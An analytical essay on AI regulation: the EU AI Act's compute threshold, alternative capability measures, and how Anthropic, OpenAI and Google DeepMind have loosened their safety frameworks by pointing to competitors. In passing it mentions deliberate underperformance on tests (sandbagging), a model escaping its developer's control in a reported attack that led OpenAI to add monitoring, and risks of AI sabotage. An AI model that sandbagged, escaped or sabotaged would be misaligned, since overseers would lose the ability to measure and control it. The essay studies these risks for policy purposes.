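The Act's wording favours tracking the largest models. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a model that led the field in 2023 no longer does. But several dangers the Act addresses do not depend on how a model ranks against others. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it can still do so after a better model comes out. Erben and colleagues reply that society may adapt, for instance by using newer AI systems for defence. That is plausible for some cyberattacks, since developers can fix the flaws that attackers exploit, but less plausible for a pathogen.

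Erben and colleagues also point out that the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk by decision, so a higher threshold need not exempt dangerous ones. But the threshold determines who has to act first. Providers must notify the Commission of models above it, while the Commission itself must find models below it, gather evidence and justify its decision. Its unit for evaluating advanced models has only about 40 people. If the Commission raises the threshold and relies on designation to catch small but dangerous models, it will need staff to look for them.

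### The Joint Research Centre study's framework

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because they thought 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They doubted that a compute threshold could track a fixed capability for long, and would use one to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their study does not represent the Commission's position.

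Under this framework, a regulator first decides how many models it needs to cover to keep up with the leading developers, and how many it can examine properly. It then sets a threshold that will still catch the right number of models at the end of the review period. Compute that grows four- to fivefold a year roughly doubles in six months. If 10^26 FLOP would catch the right number today, a regulator that reviews the threshold every six months should set it near 2 × 10^26.

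The regulator then adjusts the threshold based on what it learns from the models it examines. It should raise the threshold if evaluations consistently find little risk, and document any serious risks they find with tests and evidence from real use. As cheaper models acquire abilities that once required the largest training runs, Erben and colleagues would turn first to other legal tools, such as designation. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, since that could bring many old models into the class. They also want regulators to publish the range they expect future thresholds to fall in, so that developers aren't surprised by a rule change in the middle of a training run.

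The study describes three ways to update the threshold:

- **An automatic link.** The threshold follows the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. No official has to decide anything, but developers cannot be sure where the threshold will be when they finish training.
- **Reviews at fixed intervals.** Officials consult companies and technical experts once or twice a year. Developers know when a change may come, but AI could advance faster than the schedule allows for.
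- **Continuous assessment by a permanent expert body.** Its staff can respond to a breakthrough at once and build up knowledge between decisions. It needs more resources, and its decisions may take companies by surprise.

All three are vulnerable to strategic disclosure, in which companies time or select what they reveal to influence the threshold. An automatic link offers the clearest opportunity. If the threshold is a tenth of the largest known run, and that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. A company could raise it to 5 × 10^26 by disclosing a run of 5 × 10^27, even without releasing the resulting model. Every model between the two thresholds, including the company's own, would then leave the class, although none had become safer. A regulator could limit the damage by counting only runs it has verified and capping how far the threshold can move at once.

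If reviews were held on fixed dates, a company could withhold results until after a decision, or schedule a large training run around it. A permanent body would be harder to game if it had its own data, but it too would depend largely on what developers told it. Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer the permanent body, but also suggest reviews twice a year. The two could be combined, with permanent staff preparing the reviews and calling an extra one after a breakthrough.

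Tying the threshold to the regulator's capacity is practical, but a government that wanted fewer models regulated could then understaff the regulator. Capacity is also hard to plan for, because Erben and colleagues' own projections for the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007. Rather than regulate fewer models, a regulator can examine some more closely than others. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that regulators should focus on the small number of providers developing the most capable models. Kumar and Manning suggest adding staff and making the duties lighter for less risky models.

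Two of the study's assumptions look weaker now than they did in 2025. Erben and colleagues assumed that training compute was growing faster than algorithms were improving. If Ho's best guess is right, algorithms are improving faster, which Erben and colleagues said could force thresholds down. They also warned that compute thresholds would stop working if developers made large gains by refining existing models after their initial training, which takes comparatively little compute, but they saw no sign of this. OpenAI moved toward this approach with GPT-5, though Epoch expected the company to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

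Raising the threshold once, to 10^26 FLOP, would also help only briefly. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets about 17 months of growth. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, more models exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 than exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026.

### The politics of the threshold

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The only EU developer on Epoch's list is the French company Mistral AI, with two models at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Both would fall below a threshold of 10^26, but so would most of their American and Chinese competitors, since only two of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate exceed it.

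The German government also proposed classifying models by more than computing power, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. Depending on the criteria, this could bring more models under the rules as well as exempt some that are now covered.

Some experts on AI risk also favour an update, but for different reasons. Bertuzzi names Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has warned of extreme risks from AI, among those who supported revising the threshold together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already allows providers to contest their classification, so such a mechanism would be useful only if it made the process clearer or quicker. Those who support revision therefore do not always want lighter regulation. An expert may want a higher threshold so that a small office can concentrate on the most dangerous models, while a government may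 want it to spare a local company the cost of compliance.

In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief member states on an update to the threshold at a September meeting. It preferred to keep the matter separate from its broader simplification of EU digital rules. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one. He describes a conflict between keeping the law up to date and keeping it predictable for companies.

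The AI Act amendments summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* took effect on 27 July 2026 and left the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep up with AI. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that she cited advice from a scientific panel of 60 experts and the guidance companies receive on evaluating their models. By early December no delegated act changing the threshold had become public.

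The Commission's delay has kept the rule stable while companies learn to comply with it. But *Article 51(3)* requires an amendment when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, and the longer the Commission waits, the harder it becomes to argue that a figure from 2023 still does. If the Commission thinks 10^25 is still right, for instance because it wants to keep supervising dangerous capabilities as they become cheaper to develop, it could explain why. Developers would then know that the threshold might never rise, and critics could respond to the Commission's reasoning.

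### Computing power used after training

A threshold on training compute ignores the computing power that a model uses when it answers questions, known as inference compute. Developers have found that models often do better on hard problems if they reason at length before answering, or produce many answers and select the best. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, and a computer program can check whether an answer is right. With 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

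1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

The model's training compute is the same in both cases. A user with enough money may therefore get a model below the threshold to produce results that another user could get only from a larger model. This kind of use is also becoming more affordable. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

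Erben and colleagues would leave inference compute out of the threshold, because the businesses and people who use a model decide the amount. They would count it only when it is part of training, as when a model generates many attempted solutions and learns from the successful ones. This makes the rule workable, since a developer can't report in advance what its customers will do. But the threshold would still miss what users can gain by giving a model more inference compute. A regulator that tests a model with one attempt per question could badly underestimate what a determined user could do with it, so its tests should give the model a generous amount of compute.

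Raising or lowering the training threshold would not solve this problem, because a model's danger depends partly on how much compute its users later apply to it, and training compute doesn't measure that.

### Alternatives to training compute

Erben and colleagues considered a threshold based on the cost of training. They cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about $7 million. A fixed sum buys more compute each year, about 1.35 times as much by one estimate, so the equivalent compute threshold would rise without being revised. But it would rise only about 2.5-fold in three years, far more slowly than the compute used to train frontier models has grown. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count salaries and failed experiments, which would give companies something new to dispute.

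Test scores measure capability more directly than compute does, and the Act already allows the Commission to use them. Scores would also reflect improvements in algorithms and data, which a compute threshold misses. But a developer knows the score only after training, which is too late for early notification. Results can change with the wording of a question, and most tests cover a narrow range of skills. A developer could also deliberately make a model underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Erben and colleagues suggest combining many tests into one score, which would make any single test less important, and using it alongside training compute. The regulator could then use compute to identify a model before training and test scores to decide its status afterwards.

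In November 2026 OpenAI put forward another measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For each word fragment in a passage, the model assigns a probability p to the fragment that actually comes next. Its perplexity is

exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The score depends on the passage, so companies could compare their models only if they tested them on the same text and adjusted for how each model divides it into fragments.

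The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. AI companies would agree on a series of limits on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before training a system past each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a measure.

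Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as a threshold. If a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same perplexity with a tenth of the compute, a perplexity threshold still covers the model, and nobody has to estimate how fast algorithms are improving. But perplexity mainly reflects a model's initial training on text and captures little of what the model gains from later training or from more computing power when it runs.

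Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with others on the idea. He argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected a perplexity limit to push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and being rewarded for success. A developer could stop initial training just short of the limit and spend the remaining compute on reinforcement learning, which might make the model far more capable while hardly changing its perplexity. Nvidia's H20 similarly stayed just below the American performance threshold but gained fast memory, which the threshold did not count.

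## Safety standards that AI companies set for themselves

An AI company can change its own safety framework, so it can drop a commitment before breaking it. Companies have justified doing so by saying that their competitors may be less careful, a reason courts seldom accept from lawbreakers. The firms in *Moog* and *Wood Pulp* could not escape enforcement by pointing to others, but the same law applied to all of them. A company's framework binds only that company, so a rival with weaker safeguards isn't violating it.

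Much of the AI industry's risk management depends on safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025 and notes that most risk management initiatives remain voluntary.

### The argument from competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains an unusually explicit version of the argument. In outline:

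1. The total risk from AI depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones carry on and set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do useful safety research.
3. So a developer's safety standard should depend on what the others do.

The first premise is true, but rivals' conduct is a better reason to relax safeguards against misuse than those against accidents. If a rival offers a model that will help anyone make a chemical weapon, an attacker can use that model, so another company's refusal to help prevents little. But when the risk is that a model escapes its developer's control, each developer's model is a separate source of danger. If two developers each have a 2% chance of such an accident, the chance of at least one accident is nearly 4%. The attack on Hugging Face would have done just as much damage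 if every other lab had been careless too.

The second premise is a prediction, and some invented numbers show how much depends on it. Suppose three careless developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by accident, and a fourth, more careful one has a 1% chance. If the careful developer stops, the total risk is

1 − 0.98^3 ≈ 5.9%

If the company carries on without affecting its rivals, the total risk is 6.8%. Carrying on is safer than stopping only if the company's research and example cut each rival's risk by at least a sixth, from 2% to below about 1.67%. If competition from the company instead makes its rivals hurry, raising their risk to 2.2% each, the total reaches 7.4%.

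In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls the hoped-for influence on other companies a "Race to the Top". He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he reports, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company, and a rival's interest in a practice may not reduce the rival's risk by anything close to a sixth. Amodei also accepts that a company influences others most when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic thereby draws others into both a race towards better safety practices and a race towards superintelligence.

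Even if both premises hold, the conclusion leaves each company to judge its rivals, and several companies can reason this way at once. Each then relaxes its own safeguards because they make little difference while the others' are weak, which gives the others better evidence that it is careless.

### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, which matched dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they required. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the central promise, that Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build more powerful models outpaced its ability to provide the safeguards.

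Anthropic's promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how it grew. Both are researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), though they write in their own names. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation.

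The October 2024 revision also followed some noncompliance by Anthropic. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days later than the three-month interval the policy allowed. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. It had not designed the tests in one area to show the safety margin the policy called for, a sixfold increase in scale.

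Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. A three-day delay would not by itself justify doubling the interval. Anthropic's better reason was that frequent deadlines led to rushed, lower-quality tests, which is a defect in the rule. This shows that three months was too short for good testing, but not that a model could safely improve for six months between tests.

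Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But it no longer required the company to guard against theft by sophisticated insiders at the third level of security, ASL-3. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that level. The company explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal the model. That may well be right, but changing the requirement just before it applied invites the suspicion that Anthropic couldn't meet the old one.

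Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the structure of the policy. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do whatever its competitors do, and separately recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry. It works towards the recommendations but says it cannot commit to following them alone. Williams and Freund describe the main effects:

- Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause if it cannot keep risks acceptably low.
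- Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model has moved from Anthropic's own future commitments to the industry-wide recommendations.
- Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards. It also publishes a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals that it does not regard as binding.

Version 3.0 also removed a threshold for models able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Under the old policy, if a model reached that threshold, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, two weeks before the threshold was removed, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. The timing is probably less suspicious than it looks, since Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee,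 has said that staff were discussing a similar rewrite by January 2025. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, though it had not found that the threshold required one.

Anthropic justified the new structure by the prospect that a rival might race ahead without safeguards. It wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for, and repeated the sentence in July. Outsiders can hardly check such a forecast, though they could check a claim that a rival had already released a dangerous model without safeguards. The forecast can also help bring about what it predicts, because rivals that expected Anthropic to stop at a certain point now have less reason to stop there themselves.

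### What the latest version says about competitors

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets out three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
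| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The appendix does not commit Anthropic to delay if several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, because the first commitment lapses if even one rival is close and the second if even one is careless. This may be the most likely situation, and the competitor argument is about it. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

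The standard of evidence also makes Anthropic more likely to carry on than to delay. AI companies keep much of their safety work secret, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of how far behind its rivals are or strong evidence of how careful they are. It concedes that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgement. Under a stricter policy, Anthropic would delay unless it had strong evidence that a rival was careless.

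The first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, and Anthropic has set that bar high. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The bar is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic gives an example. If the computing power used for training and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold a year, their combined effect is ninefold. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one:

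9 × 9 = 81-fold

Under the July revision, Anthropic would not count the speed condition as met if AI systems doing research kept progress at ninefold a year when it would otherwise have slowed to threefold. AI would be doing a great deal of the work in that case, but overall progress would not have accelerated. The company wants the threshold to capture the start of rapid self-improvement, which it says has proved hard to define. It had already clarified the definition in April.

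Anthropic's unconditional commitments also fit the competitor argument poorly. Anthropic promises to keep its current protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever others do, even though a careless rival could make those protections much less useful. For the danger that a misaligned model sabotages the company's work, it promises only to report on its models and the level of risk, even though a careless rival does not reduce that danger inside Anthropic. It expects to be able to argue that its models will not do serious damage, but does not guarantee this. The better explanation is that Anthropic already has the misuse protections and doesn't know whether it can provide protections against sabotage. That is a sensible reason not to promise a safeguard, but it has little to do with competitors.

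### Honest revision or broken promise

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 but later viewed it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options if it could not provide adequate safeguards in time. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use the exception for competitors, which would tempt it to claim that it contributed little to the risk. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive duties.

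Candour removes a false assurance, and governments and the public can plan better if they know that Anthropic may not stop. But a more honest standard can still be too low, and Williams and Freund recognise several drawbacks. A pause by a leading company would have been a credible warning, whereas a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but defends a release would attract far less attention. They worry that other companies will cite Anthropic as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything like its risk reports. They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation that would solve it.

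Mowshowitz agrees that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later, but he objects that people had relied on the promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, who says the company's employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Thomas, the Anthropic employee, concedes that the early text and many staff statements gave a much firmer impression than version 3.0 does, and that the policy played some part in recruitment. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy but should still answer for breaking its word. These views are compatible, just as lawmakers can repeal a bad rule and still penalise earlier violations of it. Voluntary standards carry no fines, so most of the penalty for breaking them is lost trust.

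A much larger group criticised the company in November, the day before its shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The nonprofit's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* says that more than 1,000 people have signed it, including winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the signatories object to the loss of the pause commitment, and that some of them want AI development to slow down while others want it to speed up. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes the statement's central charge, that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first".

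The texts of the policy support the narrower charge that Anthropic weakened its commitments. Whether this made the world less safe depends on the second premise of the competitor argument, and signatures cannot settle whether that premise is true. A sharper criticism is that a company that is pulling ahead has a weaker case for saying that it must keep up. The Center for AI Safety quotes Anthropic as claiming that its faster development is "strengthening our leadership position". Outsiders could reasonably ask Anthropic how large it thinks its lead is, although being first in the market is not the same as having the lead that Appendix A requires.

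Anthropic then slowed its AI development, though it hadn't promised to. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (Reuters) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced the company had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop later ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up.

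Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence against both the competitor argument and its critics. A leading company slowed down alone, apparently without expecting to lose its influence, even though no pause commitment required it to. In the spring, Mowshowitz had promised to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks is short, and Anthropic can resume whenever it likes, although Amodei said it would extend the delay if safety progress by January did not satisfy him.

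Anthropic has also met some of its non-binding goals, so such goals can evidently lead to work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, almost three months early, the company finished a system for finding ways around its own safeguards that was meant to match all the outside participants in its reward programme. But Anthropic chooses the goals and mostly judges for itself whether it has met them, so a good record may partly reflect easy goals.

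### Allowances for rivals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has made its safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that the release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

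Google DeepMind's equivalent is looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that version 3.0 of the company's framework lets it justify a release on the grounds that the release adds little risk compared with competitors' models. Version 2.0 had no such provision. The company says it assesses risk "holistically" but does not specify a method.

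| Framework | What allows weaker safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a catastrophe | Consult governments and make the case publicly where possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
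| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival has developed or released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm it, acknowledge the change, add no meaningful risk and stay safer than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | The model adds little risk compared with competitors' models | No method specified |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing needs to happen, because the stronger safeguards are only recommendations | Delay only if Anthropic leads or all relevant rivals are careful |

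OpenAI's clause requires the most evidence, because OpenAI must confirm that something has already happened. Its weakness is the last condition, which requires only that OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI scored 80 and a careless rival 30, the condition would let OpenAI drop to 31. If the rival then fell to 20, OpenAI could fall to 21. The separate requirement not to add meaningful risk should prevent this, but OpenAI applies that test itself, and the test is easier to pass for misuse risks when rivals are less careful. Stelling and colleagues raise the same concern about several frameworks, that one company's lower standard could become the baseline for the others. They also cite the opposing view of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

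Anthropic's broader exception appeared in October 2024, OpenAI's clause in April 2025 and Google DeepMind's in September 2025. This order suggests that the companies may have copied one another, though they may also have responded to the same competition. The idea had spread before version 3.0, so Williams and Freund's worry about imitation is now about how much further companies will go.

### Normalization of deviance

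A standard can also weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The design allowed for no damage to the rings. When engineers found that gas had eroded one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they analysed the problem and concluded that the joint was still safe enough. Later flights came back with more damage, and each time the engineers widened the range they considered acceptable.

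Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. When a departure from the standard does not end in an accident, it becomes the baseline for judging the next one. She found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's procedures and believed it was safe to fly. No single decision looked reckless, because each differed only slightly from the one before.

The mistake lies in treating the absence of an accident as strong evidence of safety. Before the disaster the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of such a record would still have been

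0.96^24 ≈ 38%

AI companies have even less evidence to rely on. Ten releases without a catastrophe are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk of up to 26% per release. Each new model is also more capable than the last, so earlier successes may be weak evidence that it is safe.

The shuttle engineers could have learned more from the same flights. All four of the coldest earlier launches had damaged the O-rings, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones. The day before the launch, which took place in very cold weather, the engineers looked mainly at the flights with damage, and this hid the pattern. Engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised waiting for warmer weather, but its managers withdrew the advice after NASA objected.

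A company that drops a safeguard may have learned that it is unnecessary, or may just have become used to working without it. It has learned this if it has a test result that would have been different had the safeguard been needed. For example, it could remove a filter in a controlled setting, pay skilled attackers to misuse the model, and find that they get no dangerous help. Having released three models without the filter and seen no harm is much weaker evidence. The case for dropping the safeguard is stronger still if the company said in advance what result would justify the change, if someone who gains nothing from the release judged the result, and if the company also tightens its rules when tests go badly.

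By this standard, Anthropic's longer testing interval was partly justified learning, since the company had found that rushing harmed its tests. Version 3.0 doesn't fit well as either justified learning or normalization. The engineers Vaughan studied had come to believe that the risk was acceptable, but Anthropic openly dropped its pause commitment without claiming that its models had become less dangerous. Its new structure may still make normalization easier. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told *Time* that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise slowly without any single moment setting off an alarm. Mowshowitz quotes him calling this a "frog-boiling" effect.

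OpenAI, by contrast, tightened its safety standards after the Hugging Face attack. The company had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. According to Constantin, it now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The system checks every word fragment, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to the computing power needed. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, placed a new model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first the company had put there. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework and could have redefined the level to exclude the model. But it tightened its monitoring only after an accident, and a company that waits for an accident with a more dangerous model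 may not get the chance to correct its standards afterward.

### What outsiders can check

Gradual weakening is harder to detect when the original commitments are vague, as most are. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI rated the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting measures that at least one of them already promises.

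Some of the weakest areas are among the most important for judging whether a company has kept its commitments. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Nine of the 12 scored zero for committing to look for kinds of risk not yet identified. None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Most described pausing in phrases such as "may consider", which a company can hardly violate.

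These scores measure what companies wrote, while the study of the White House commitments tried to measure what they had done. A company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. The benchmark also reflects SaferAI's view of good risk management, and Anthropic's rating predates version 3.0 of its policy. Even so, the scores help explain why recorded violations of these frameworks are rare, since many of the commitments are too vague to be clearly broken.

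Small changes of wording can make a framework vaguer. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places between February and August 2025, and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had promised to update its safety arguments as it learned more about threats, but later wrote that it "may" do so if it considered this necessary. Neither company gave clear reasons for the changes. Anthropic published a long explanation of version 3.0 of its framework, so critics could argue with it in detail.

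California's SB 53 now requires some of this openness by making large frontier developers publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. A change like xAI's, if it was material, would need an explanation today. The law sets no standard for the reasons, so a company could presumably cite its competitors. It also doesn't require advance publication, so a company could weaken a safeguard, release a model under the weaker version and explain the change up to 30 days after making it. Anthropic's own policy is stricter on this point, since it commits the company to publishing each new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of the differences.

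The 30-day rule may also not cover the documents that people argue about most. Like OpenAI, Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate compliance framework, and it describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Anthropic could therefore probably drop the policy's promise to delay when it leads the field without having to explain the change to California, unless the compliance framework contains the same promise.

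## When to revise, relax or enforce

A company can rewrite its own safety framework for almost any reason, but lawmakers who change a rule that protects other people should be able to show that the change serves those people. A high violation rate isn't enough to show that. Six questions, asked in order, can help decide what to do about a rule that many companies seem to ignore.

| Question | Response that the answer supports |
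|---|---|
| Is it a violation at all? | If companies have only crossed a trigger, lawfully avoided the rule or not yet reached the deadline, there is nothing to enforce. Check whether the rule's scope still fits its purpose. |
| What causes the violations? | If companies can't comply, change the demand or the deadline. If they can't tell what the rule means, rewrite or explain it. If they are saving money or copying rivals, enforce it. |
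| Does the rule's purpose still hold, and how much harm does actual practice do? | If the purpose has gone or the harm is too small to justify the cost, repeal the rule. Otherwise keep the purpose and look for the best means. |
| Has the regulator tried enforcement at a level that could work? | If not, try that before relaxing the rule. If it has failed, redesign the rule so that violations are easier to detect. |
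| Would a change reward violators? | If so, keep the penalties for past violations. |
| Could the harm be irreversible? | If so, require stronger evidence before relaxing the rule, but not before tightening it. |

The order prevents some common mistakes. A regulator that starts with enforcement may fine companies for breaking a rule they could not have followed, and a legislator who starts with the rule's purpose may redesign a rule that nobody has broken.

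The savings from repeal are also easy to overestimate. If 90 of 100 companies skip a safety test that costs $1 million, repeal saves the industry $10 million, because only ten companies were paying for the test. Enforcement would cost the industry another $90 million and produce 90 more tests. Lawmakers should compare that added cost with the benefit of the added tests, since repeal would hardly change what most of the companies do.

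### Enforcement at a level that could work

A regulator has not really tested a rule until companies have good reason to expect that breaking it will cost more than obeying it. But heavy fines from the start would also punish companies that were only confused. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite propose that regulators start with persuasion and move to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence for companies that still don't comply. They draw these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. A company that misunderstood the rule will usually comply once somebody explains it, but one that was saving money by breaking it may refuse, which justifies the next step. Once the company complies, the regulator becomes cooperative again.

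Persuasion works only if companies believe the regulator could impose its most severe sanctions. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models suit this approach fairly well, since they range from informal dialogue to fines and the recall of a model. California's attorney general has far fewer ways to escalate under SB 53, because the penalties are modest and developers hold no licence that could be suspended.

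Ayres and Braithwaite also recognised that a regulator that deals with the same companies for years may become too friendly with them. They suggested giving public-interest groups access to the regulator's information and the power to act when the regulator does not. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties. Gradual escalation suits late paperwork, but it is too slow when a company is about to release a model that could do irreversible damage.

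### Why irreversible harm raises the standard for relaxing a rule

Suppose lawmakers are thinking of dropping a security rule. If the rule is unnecessary, dropping it saves an amount S over the next ten years. If the rule is needed, dropping it causes a net loss L. Where p is the probability that the rule is needed, dropping it is worthwhile if

p < S ÷ (S + L)

Let S be $200 million. If the harm is reversible, lawmakers who drop the rule by mistake can restore it after a year, at a loss of perhaps $30 million. They could then reasonably drop a rule that was about 87% likely to be needed. But if dropping the rule lets a thief copy a dangerous model, the thief will still have the copy after the rule is restored. If that loss is $1.8 billion, lawmakers should drop the rule only if the probability that it is needed is below 10%.

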